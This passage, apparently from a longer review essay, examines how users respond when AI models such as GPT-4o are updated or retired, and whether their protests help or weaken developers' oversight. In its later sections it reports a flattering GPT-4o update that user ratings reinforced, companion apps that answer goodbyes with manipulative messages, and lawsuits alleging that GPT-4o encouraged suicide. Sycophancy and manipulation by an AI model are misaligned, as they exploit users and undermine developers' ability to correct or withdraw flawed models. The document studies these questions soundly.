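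Some of these users thought GPT-5 had replaced their companion with someone else, as De Freitas and colleagues' account would suggest. But others believed the companion was still there. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the same Reddit community. Participants generally saw model changes as something the company did to their companions, almost as if it had "silenced" them. One survey respondent said the company refused "to let him speak".

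If a user believes an update has silenced her companion without changing who it is, she could score low on perceived identity discontinuity and still be distraught. She can also try to rescue the companion by moving it elsewhere. Several participants did this by copying their records and instructions to a rival chatbot and carrying on there. One reported that the companion, now on xAI's Grok, "still says all the same things", though perhaps a little less poetically. These people evidently did not think the companion was the model that had produced its words.

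Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) similarly found in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that people's reactions depend on how they attribute agency, how human the companion seems, and whether they think the loss is final.

Two remarks in Lee and colleagues' study come closer to self-extension. One respondent complained of being less able to "self-manage" after the changes, which had also upset a rhythm of life that the respondent had worked out. Another compared the change to "losing" oneself, although it is unclear from the paper whose self they meant. The limb account predicts that users will feel they have lost an ability, but someone who had organised her days around a diary app might say much the same if its developer ruined it.

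### Did the assistant get worse?

Users who complain about an update may be right. Users who defended GPT-4o often said newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as bereavement, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran each conversation five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 10.

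Average empathy scores were almost identical (8.73, 8.80 and 8.83). GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy.

I don't think the study can support that conclusion. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than GPT-5, the scoring tool belongs to the researchers' own company, and the scores are so close to the maximum that a difference would be hard to detect. More importantly, a model can score well on a clinical rubric and still sound wrong to someone who has talked to its predecessor every day for a year. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, which the rubric did not cover. Still, the results suggest that "worse" is too simple a description, since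 the newer model would probably have served some vulnerable users better.

### Learning the assistant again

For people who use an assistant mainly for work, the main difficulty with an update may be relearning how to use it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a public chatbot and found that people settled into habits of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started to vary their phrasing again, about as much as beginners do. But these users chose to move and could still use the old model, so they may have been curious rather than struggling.

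Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much of the improvement from a better model depends on users adapting their prompts. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture in ten tries with a randomly assigned image generator. People using DALL-E 3 made closer matches than those using the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of that improvement. The other half came from the way DALL-E 3 users had adapted their prompts, which were 24 per cent longer on average.

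So a user who keeps her old habits may miss half the benefit of a better model. She can probably catch up, since people at all skill levels adapted in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. When GPT-4 instead rewrote the prompts of a third group without telling them, DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58 per cent. But nobody in the experiment switched models, so we can learn little from it about what Ines loses if instructions she has refined for two years stop working. She may also find it harder to adapt, because mistakes are much easier to see in a picture than in a translated contract.

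An update can also make a user's knowledge of the assistant's faults out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that users learn when to trust a system's advice, and that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned. Suppose the old model made ten mistakes in a long contract, nine of them in deadlines. The user checked every deadline, so only one mistake reached the client. The new model makes four mistakes, none in deadlines. If the user still checks only the deadlines, all four reach the client, three more than before.

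Not everyone would suffer this way. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) notes that an update can improve a system overall while making it worse for particular users. Wu similarly concluded from the campaign to keep GPT-4o that the effects of updates differ between users and between uses.

Users can go through all this without the assistant being part of them, just as a carpenter has to get used to a new saw whether or not the old one felt like part of her arm. People who see the assistant as a companion have to relearn too. Lee and colleagues' participants repeated "anchor words" to bring back a companion's personality after an update, and some rewrote their instructions to avoid triggering the new restrictions. They used much the same skill as Ines, for a different purpose.

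Even in research on IT identity, there seems to be no published test of whether people resist updates more when they regard a technology as part of themselves. Godinho and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users but did not ask about updates.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A user who is grieving, one who feels diminished and one who has a worse product could all write that the assistant "used to work better". (*Mutual Wanting in Human-AI Interaction* counted 187 instances of that complaint.) Researchers would learn more by following the same users through an update and measuring several things before and after it:

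- Quality: users compare unlabelled answers from the old and new versions to the kinds of request they usually make. If they prefer the new answers, a decline in quality probably doesn't explain their complaints.
- Ability: users rate their own skill at their work, in questions that don't mention the assistant, and do some of that work without it. If Ines rates herself a worse translator after the update although her unaided work is as good as ever, this would suggest self-extension. The rating should recover once she has mastered the new version.
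- Attachment: users say whether they miss the old version's company. If they still miss it when their work is going as well as before, attachment is the likelier explanation.

Telling some users about an update that had not happened would also help. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that merely suspecting a change can affect users. Among participants whose companion had not changed, expected mourning was higher when the company offered a return to the old version (16) than when it did not (8). The researchers think the offer may have made people wonder whether something had changed. This could explain some reports of a companion's personality drifting between updates, but developers can also change a model's settings without announcing it.

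### Updates that users welcomed

The backlash against GPT-5 was unusual. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* reports that after Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. OpenAI's releases had a slight positive effect on average, and opinion recovered with GPT-5.1. Users liked Claude 4 largely because it worked well with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. We would expect people to judge a tool this way, although GPT-5's release also took an old model away, which not every release does.

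Attachment evidently doesn't make people oppose every change, since some people with AI companions welcomed updates. One of Lee and colleagues' respondents was pleased that a companion on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", and others felt that larger memory limits had deepened the relationship.

People may also accept an update more easily if they can undo it. When De Freitas and colleagues told participants that they could return to the old version of a companion that had turned cold, expected mourning fell from 51 to 39. That was still more than twice the level among people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed.

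## How do people react when the model is retired?

When a model is retired, some users grieve, some complain that they can't work as before, and some are angry that nobody consulted them. Many try to rebuild what they had somewhere else. Very few say they have lost part of themselves, but researchers don't seem to have asked users about this in any study of a retirement. Users can't normally undo a retirement, although GPT-4o's users once got OpenAI to reverse one within days.

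### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints about disrupted work routines and posts from people who felt bereft. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return. He admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. Only paying users got GPT-4o back. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

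On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went through with the plan. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models gave people more control over warmth and tone. If OpenAI counted all its users, the percentage understates demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1 per cent could mean several hundred thousand people.

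### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent described practical dependence on GPT-4o, mostly for work, and 27 per cent described attachment to it, including 6 per cent that described both. One user had made GPT-4o a "partner" in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

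Neither category is self-extension, though a few remarks come close to it. One user wrote, "Rest in latent space, my love. My home. My soul." But people also call their lovers "my soul," and this user was saying goodbye as if to another person. A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. One speaker said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet," which describes an influence on the speaker rather than a part of them.

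If any of Lai's posters felt diminished, they were probably among those who wrote about work, but a short post seldom shows whether someone feels less able or has only lost a good tool.

Wu's much larger collection has the same limitation. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship, 30.6 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29.3 per cent users' rights, and 28.2 per cent the lack of an equal alternative; a post could give two reasons. Only 11.4 per cent mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together, where self-extension would be most likely to appear, and most of those posts also mentioned trust or a relationship. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into these categories, and Wu has not finished checking its classifications against human judgements.

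### Anger at having no choice

Lai also looked for reactance, the urge to resist when people feel a freedom has been taken away, and to get it back. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. For example, a teenager who didn't much want to go to a party may become eager to go once her parents forbid it.

Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and other lists to identify two kinds of protest: claims about rights, consent or having a say, and expressions of grief, attachment or betrayal.

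| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Grief, attachment or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| In coercive terms, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai found that posts with coercive language talked more about rights but expressed no more grief. If the language were simply a sign of a more upset user, we would expect more grief too. The pattern fits reactance. On this reading, users were objecting to being overruled, as in one user's complaint that "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." That objection was partly separate from missing the model, and a user could feel it about a model she neither loved nor counted as part of herself.

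As Lai acknowledges, 31 posts can't prove much. The 51.6 per cent is 16 posts, with the usual margin of error running from about 35 to 68 per cent. The finding about grief is even weaker, because it rests on four posts (12.9 per cent). Even if grief were twice as common among people who felt coerced, a sample this small might not show it. These margins also hold only if each post came from a different person, but 381 accounts wrote all 1,482 posts, so a handful of people could have written most of the 31.

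The word lists are also a problem, because people who complain that a company forced something on them are likely to mention choice or rights as part of that complaint. The association may reflect how people phrase complaints more than why they were angry. A better test would be to offer randomly chosen users continued access to a retired model. If reactance explains the anger, the offer should calm people even if they never open the old model. If the limb account is right, the offer alone shouldn't restore a user's lost ability.

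### China's user-made characters

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI services that imitate people. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that the rules bar services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships." They also forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

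On the same day, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew the characters that users had created, each with its own personality and voice. Qwen shut its characters down at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang. The published descriptions of the rules don't suggest that they ban such characters for adults, so the companies probably chose to comply by removing all of them. Both companies kept their chatbots running, but users lost the character they had been talking to, much as Rui's companion did.

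For its 2026 article *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) interviewed more than ten users who had lost AI partners. More than one said that the character had grown into an ideal partner, or even "another dimension of oneself". No account of a retirement comes closer to describing self-extension. But the interviewees were also describing a partner, and the article doesn't report that any of them felt less capable afterwards. One woman had first turned to AI for advice on her failing hotpot restaurant, and only later chose a character as a boyfriend. When she cut her hand chopping vegetables a month after he vanished, she missed being able to send him a photograph and have him fuss over her.

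In public, however, some users said they had no emotional dependence on their characters and were defending their "digital intellectual property". According to 凤凰网, they said this partly to win outsiders' support, and many were ashamed of these relationships because people around them had reacted with scorn. Admitting to love would also have weakened their case under rules against emotional dependence. So researchers can't take protesters' public reasons at face value, including those given in #keep4o.

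Still, the claim to ownership may have been sincere. One woman, Zhan Wei, had spent three days adjusting her character's voice, down to whether the ends of particular words rose or fell. Effort like this tends to produce psychological ownership. But a graduate student also grieved for a character that another user had created. She had talked to him for 673 days and couldn't transfer any of their conversations because she hadn't made him.

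Users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms, and some sued. Others refused the official transfer scheme and gave the replacement app bad reviews. One man posted a screenshot of his order for 500 grams of fresh cow dung, to be delivered to the founder's address. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting conversations, and dozens of people reported reviving their characters with it. Some users loaded their records into programs on their own computers, where no company could remove them.

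These copies were not always satisfactory. A woman who goes by Yezi had modelled her character on an ex-boyfriend. She paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a summary and rebuilt him on another service within days. The new version had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of his own, but she was happy because he was still there. Sixth Tone describes a woman, who may well be Yezi, who also modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend, exchanged about 35,000 messages with him and paid to recreate him elsewhere. She said it never felt the same. If she is Yezi, she was both glad to have the copy and aware that it fell short.

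### What people believe they have lost

Whether people copy a companion or mourn it seems to depend on what they think it is. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, studied this when the developer of Soulmate, an AI companion app, shut it down in 2023. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions shortly before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another service.

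Scientific American reports that Soulmate users who grieved for their companion understood it was not a real person, but felt that their feelings about the connection were real. As Lai summarises the study, some users saw the companion as an idea or a set of data that they could "reincarnate" elsewhere, while others saw it as inseparable from the app, which made the shutdown final for them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read about 800 posts from Reddit communities for users of Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and other chatbots. Like the people Lee and colleagues studied, many of these users regarded the companion as separate from the company and the model. Only a small minority thought the model was the companion. One user in that minority had a "family" of characters in GPT-4o and concluded that the same characters in GPT-5 would have all their memories but would be different beings.

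This seems to conflict with Lai, who says that #keep4o posters consistently treated GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI's service, and uses this to explain why so few of them wrote about moving elsewhere. Wu likewise found that only 2.3 per cent of posts were mainly about alternatives. But someone who has happily moved her companion to Grok has little reason to campaign for GPT-4o. The hashtag probably attracted people who thought the model was irreplaceable, so Lai's description may fit the campaigners but not users in general.

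It also mattered whether people thought the loss was permanent. Those who thought they could reverse it often got stuck trying. One user kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called it an addiction. People who accepted that the companion had gone were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. So were people who had ended the relationship themselves, though they may have ended it because they were already ready to move on.

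Nobody has studied the equivalent beliefs about self-extension, but it should matter in a similar way whether Ines, the translator, thinks her ability lies in her own saved instructions or in the model.

### The voice modes

OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's two older voice modes, Standard and Advanced, on 11 December 2026. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that, according to OpenAI, nearly all voice users have already moved to the newer GPT-Live. Advanced voice will remain available for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them.

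This is OpenAI's second attempt to retire Standard voice, and GPT-4o's retirement also followed a reversal. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) ("Minus two modes") recounts that OpenAI planned to withdraw Standard voice on 9 September 2025 but dropped the plan a day later after complaints. Users who remember both reversals may reasonably think that protest works, which gives them a reason to protest regardless of how attached they are to the product.

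Some complaints are about ability more than companionship. In a 2025 post titled *Concern*, a user of OpenAI's forum wrote that talking to ChatGPT "suits the way my brain works" and was faster than typing. Advanced voice gave this user shallower answers and could not run the custom tools they had built. The user may have lost an extension of their own thinking or just software that worked, and the plain mode they asked for would fix either problem.

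A petition against the December retirement, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), likewise appeals to work, education, accessibility and the freedom to choose. Its opening demands say little about grief, although the petition calls on OpenAI to preserve the original character of all nine voices. Given the Chinese case, we should be careful about inferring from this that the signatories aren't attached to the voices. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* describes the protesters as a small but vocal group.

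### Which remedies have been tested?

No one seems to have run a controlled test of any remedy during a real retirement. The closest is an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people expected to mourn less if they could return to the old version of a companion. But those people were only imagining an update, and they might have felt differently if it had happened.

#### Notice

Advance notice is the easiest remedy to provide, and Platformer argues that people need at least several months of it. Notice lets users say goodbye. After GPT-4o's sudden removal, one poster quoted by Lai wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Soulmate's users had that chance, and Banks found that many prepared for the end together with their companions, but she also found deep grief among them. Because every Soulmate user had some warning, her study can't show whether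 they would have felt worse without it.

Advance notice doesn't seem to prevent protest. Posts with the #keep4o hashtag peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than after the unannounced removal in August. This is a weak test of notice, though, because by February the campaign was organised and the loss looked permanent. OpenAI also gave only fifteen days' notice, much less than Platformer recommends.

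A warning helps only people who see it and can act on it. Zhan Wei was dealing with a death in her family when her character's service ended, and she found out three days later, when she wanted to talk to him about the death. The restaurant owner knew the date but was working until nearly one in the morning and never got round to thinking about it.

#### Continued access

Continued access is the remedy most likely to satisfy everyone, because it lets attached users keep their companion, working users keep their tool, and angry users choose for themselves. OpenAI tried it between August 2025 and February 2026 and used feedback from users to change later models, but nobody measured whether the extra six months made the final loss easier. The delay may have helped some people move on and encouraged others to hope that OpenAI would reverse its decision again.

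Programmers can still use GPT-4o through the API, but a user who pays one to bring back her companion may find that it differs somewhat from the one she lost. Wu points out that the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024, before some of the updates that ChatGPT users had come to know.

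Keeping every model running forever would be expensive, and some models may be unsafe. Developers could release a retired model for people to run themselves, as a few #keep4o posts asked. Users would then be protected from losing the model again, but the developer could no longer correct or recall it.

#### Export of memory

Exporting conversations and memories should help people who believe that their companion can move, but it does little for someone who believes that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Companies have also made exporting harder than necessary. According to 凤凰网, users of one Chinese service had to select messages one at a time, so some paid for help or used Xue's tool.

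Exporting records may also prolong distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that platforms let people export their records, but they also want clear endings so that users don't get trapped in attempts at repair. The user who kept reviving a companion had plenty of records, which she could use to try again. A readable archive that people can keep but not easily load into another chatbot might avoid this, though it could frustrate people like Yezi, who was glad to have her copy.

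#### Farewells and designed endings

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants platforms to give people ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and propose that companions be designed from the start to have an ending. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cartoon cloud, which people know will disperse. It helps a shy user practise talking to people, suggests ending the relationship once she has made progress, and reminds her that she will keep the skills. They also suggest "sunset modes", in which a companion could talk about its coming withdrawal.

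Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer these ideas for discussion and say they have not tested them. They also acknowledge that some users have no accepting friends or family to move on to. A company might also abuse a farewell feature, and could easily use a model's last conversation to advertise its replacement. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports research by De Freitas and others in which many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages. These messages sometimes led users to engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye.

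#### Time with both models

As far as we can tell from the limb account, Ines would need practice more than a farewell, because she feels that she has lost an ability. Ideally, she would have a few weeks to use the old and new models side by side on her own contracts. Some organisations already get something similar. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that their workspaces can turn on selected older models for a limited period while people adapt. Business and education customers could also keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, whereas a freelance translator with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription had to stop using it on 13 February.

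## Does users' resistance weaken oversight of models or add to it?

Advance notice, exports and farewells may make a model's retirement easier to bear, but many protesters want the developer to change its mind. A successful protest weakens oversight if the model is unsafe. Protest is also a kind of oversight, though. So far, users' protests have delayed one well-known retirement and influenced the design of later models. Nobody has shown that people who count a model as part of themselves played a special role in either.

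### How a flawed model could stay in service

A model can become hard to withdraw without anyone intending it. Suppose a model flatters its users, and some of them start to feel that it is part of how they think. They rate its answers highly, and the developer uses their ratings to train a successor that flatters a little more. When the company's safety staff want to withdraw the model, these users threaten to cancel their subscriptions and complain to journalists. The managers put off the decision, and more people start to depend on the model.

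The weakest part of this argument is the role of identification. People who protested against the loss of GPT-4o mostly wrote about love, work or being overruled, and very few wrote as if they had lost part of themselves. A manager facing many cancellations may not care why users cancelled. But if identification makes people no more likely to protest than ordinary fondness does, research on artificial limbs has little to add to the argument.

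The evidence about ratings is better. Anthropic's researchers found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or actions. OpenAI gave more direct evidence when it explained the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. It said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay drafted partly with AI, reports secondhand that people who tested the flattering version came back more often.

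Users' ratings had helped to produce the fault in that update, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because other users had mocked it in public.

Users' complaints can also shape later models. When OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that feedback from some paying subscribers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Making those models warmer wasn't necessarily a failure of oversight, since a warm model can still tell users they are wrong. It would be a failure if the flattery had returned with the warmth, but the announcement includes no measurements of flattery. The protesters' influence on GPT-5.1 didn't last long, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after it retired GPT-4o.

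Users' affection can also help keep a model available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, to programmers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives as one reason that the model was "beloved by many users". But Anthropic also considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out, so this case doesn't show that affection can keep a flawed model available. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

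### GPT-4o's retirement was delayed

GPT-4o is the best test of whether protest can block a withdrawal. Protests in August 2025 kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, but larger protests in February 2026 did not prevent its removal. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will also remove it from the API on 14 January 2027, so programmers will lose access too.

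Whether the delay weakened oversight depends on whether GPT-4o was unsafe. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, with similar allegations about suicides and delusions.

OpenAI's retirement announcement doesn't mention lawsuits or safety, but safety may still have played a part, since a company facing such lawsuits has an obvious reason not to call its own product dangerous. The timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the retirement. But the lawsuits do show that OpenAI was under pressure to withdraw the model, as well as pressure from protesters to keep it.

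No one seems to have estimated how much harm GPT-4o did in those extra months that its replacement would not have done. OpenAI also added safeguards to GPT-4o during that time.

### 800,000 users and 20,000 signatures

OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, repeat an estimate of 800,000, which is 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's percentage was for a day, so if half of those users opened ChatGPT on a given day, the daily figure would be 400,000. But someone who used GPT-4o twice a week would be missing from the count on most days. We can't be much more precise than "hundreds of thousands".

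A petition to keep GPT-4o reportedly gathered about 20,000 signatures. That would be one signature for every 40 of the model's estimated 800,000 users, or one for every 40,000 people who used ChatGPT in a week. Some signatories may never have used GPT-4o, and some devoted users won't have heard of the petition, so the ratio is weak evidence of what users who didn't sign wanted.

The money was probably not decisive. If every signatory had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $400,000 a month, which is trivial for a company of its size. If all 800,000 had done so, it would have lost $16 million a month. The protesters' influence more likely came from publicity and from the chance that quieter customers agreed with them.

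The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. People who love a model know they will lose it when it is retired, but most of the people it would harm if it stayed don't know that yet, so they don't start petitions. The volume of protest is therefore a poor guide to whether a retirement does more good than harm. The share of users attached to the model is also a poor guide, because it ignores how much each of them loses. For example, the small number of customers who use a shop's wheelchair ramp doesn't justify removing it.

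A small group can also keep a campaign going for a long time. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in October 2026 that the GPT-4o campaign was trending on X again, eight months after the model's retirement. Users had also filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with Sam Altman with requests for its return. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its withdrawal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going") describes a new demand from the campaigner BlueBeba, who wants OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, under a suitable licence. OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret and would not have to run the model.

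BlueBeba complains that OpenAI considers GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. The objection is fair if OpenAI is retiring the model only because it is troublesome to run, but it wouldn't be if OpenAI thought GPT-4o was dangerous, because the company couldn't recall copies of the model once it had released them.

### What users notice

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but users find out how it behaves in their own work. Ines, the translator, could keep 20 old clauses with deadlines and give them to her assistant every Monday. If it started dropping "working" from "ten working days", she would know within a week, whether or not the developer had announced a change. She might well notice before the developer did, since few companies test for errors in German deadlines.

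Users have caught changes that OpenAI had not clearly announced. In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional conversations to a model it thought would handle them better. The users' protest improved public oversight, because people can't judge a model properly if they don't know which one they are talking to. But the system was a safety measure, and many of them wanted it removed, which might have weakened OpenAI's own oversight of those conversations.

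A month earlier, ChatGPT had begun choosing a model for its users without showing which one. Some users suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Platformer reports that Altman responded by promising that ChatGPT would display the model in use. Displaying the model can benefit everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who never cared about GPT-4o.

Users can also suspect changes that never happened, as some of De Freitas and colleagues' participants may have. Ines's 20 clauses are better evidence than her impression that the assistant "feels different", and a developer would have less excuse for ignoring them.

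The developer isn't a neutral overseer either, because it earns money from people's use of a model and pays for the computers that run it. Anthropic says that it retires old models to make capacity available for new ones, and OpenAI says that retirement lets it concentrate on the models most people use. These are reasonable business decisions, but they aren't about safety, so users who resist such a retirement may cost the company money without making anyone less safe. Resistance threatens oversight mainly when the developer is withdrawing a model because something is wrong with it, and users can't tell when that is so unless the developer says so.

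### Who may overrule a user's account of her own experience?

Suppose a woman says that GPT-4o helped her think, and OpenAI or a psychologist replies that she is confused about what a chatbot is. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions often give this kind of reply without having earned the authority to do so. By authority they mean epistemic authority, the standing to make claims that others should defer to. In their view, an institution that overrides people's accounts of their own experience has to meet three conditions:

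- It starts by presuming that people are competent to report what they experience.
- It shows that its grounds for overriding them are good enough.
- It does this openly, so that others can correct it.

Bye and Kuhlmann think that companies and regulators often rely on market position or official standing instead. When GPT-4o's users protested, critics treated what they said as a symptom of dependency, not as testimony about what they were losing. Users who then disagree only seem to confirm that they are dependent. Bye and Kuhlmann contrast this with medicine, where clinicians assess each patient's risk of drug dependence and don't presume that every patient is compromised. They believe the harm falls most heavily on neurodivergent people and people in crisis, some of whom may have nobody else to talk to.

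Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that treating these relationships as errors infringes cognitive liberty, roughly a person's freedom to direct her own mind without interference. Someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto's notebook could go further and say that withdrawing an assistant removes part of its user's mind. Their argument does not depend on that claim. They take no position on whether users are right about what AI is, and they accept that companies can exploit lonely people by simulating affection.

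A developer could accept nearly all of this and still withdraw the model. The woman knows better than anyone whether GPT-4o comforted her, but she doesn't know whether it encouraged a stranger's delusion. She may also be badly placed to judge whether it has been flattering her, because flattery works best on people who don't notice it. The people it harmed most may be unable to report it at all. A developer that withdraws a model because of how it behaves across millions of conversations is making a claim about the model, and doesn't have to dispute her account of her own experience. Bye and Kuhlmann make much the same distinction between warning people about a product and telling them how to interpret their experience of it.

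The appeal to cognitive liberty also has a problem, as in the case of Rita Leggett's implant, because a right to be free from interference does not obviously oblige a company to keep a product running.

So Bye and Kuhlmann have a better case against dismissing users than against retiring models. Their case against dismissing users is strongest when a developer doesn't disclose its reasons for retiring a model. If safety was part of why OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users never had a chance to examine the evidence or respond to it.

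### Who would correct a faulty pair?

Gutoreva and colleagues would place much of the responsibility for oversight in the relationship between user and assistant. They argue in *AI as Part of Self* that conventional oversight can't cover some of what matters, because an assistant influences what people notice and consider before they start to deliberate. In their scheme, the person sets goals and makes value judgements while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives, and each constrains the other.

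Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people may lose skills, defer to the AI out of habit, and eventually find their independent judgement too hard to recover. They suggest measuring how tightly a person and an AI are coupled, either by how well the decisions of one predict those of the other or by how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure shows whether their decisions are right. If Ines and her assistant agree about every deadline, they may have translated all of them correctly or made the same mistake in all of them.

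Such a pair seems unlikely to discover its mistake. The assistant dropped the word, and Ines doesn't notice that it's missing. Jaswant Singh Chail's weeks of conversation with Sarai did not correct his delusion either, and someone outside the pair had to stop him.

Some faults are also almost impossible to notice within any one pair. If an assistant gets a deadline wrong in one contract out of 50, Ines may put it down to bad luck, but anyone comparing the work of a thousand translators would see the pattern. To act on it, that person would need the power to change or withdraw the model, which is the external control the proposal is supposed to replace.

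Gutoreva and colleagues may not mean to abolish outside control. They object to "the external control of either party alone" and address their design principles to engineers and governance bodies. If they mean only that outside control is insufficient, they are probably right, since a regulator can't sit beside every user. But then their scheme would supplement outside control, and developers would still need to be able to withdraw a model its users liked.

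### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The two companies' published policies leave the decision to retire a model with the company. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* are written for programmers who build on the models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions; previews may get only about two weeks | 60 days for publicly released models |
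| Exceptions | Less notice if safety or compliance requires it | None listed |
| The model's weights | No promise to keep them | Kept for at least the lifetime of the company |
| Use after retirement | Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | No general promise, but it hopes to make past models available again |

Anthropic now usually gives little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. Claude Opus 3 had more than six months' notice, but every retirement date the company set in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days. OpenAI appears to have missed its own minimum with GPT-4o. A version of its list of shutdowns with entries up to 20 July 2026 does not include the one in January 2027, so programmers must have had less than six months' warning. The exception for safety or compliance would allow that, but it is unclear whether OpenAI relied on it.

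OpenAI's exception matters for oversight because it lets the company withdraw a dangerous model quickly, however many customers object. But neither policy describes a way for users to contest a retirement, or commits the company to publishing its safety reasons. A commitment to publish those reasons would answer much of Bye and Kuhlmann's complaint with little downside, and it would not give protesters a veto.

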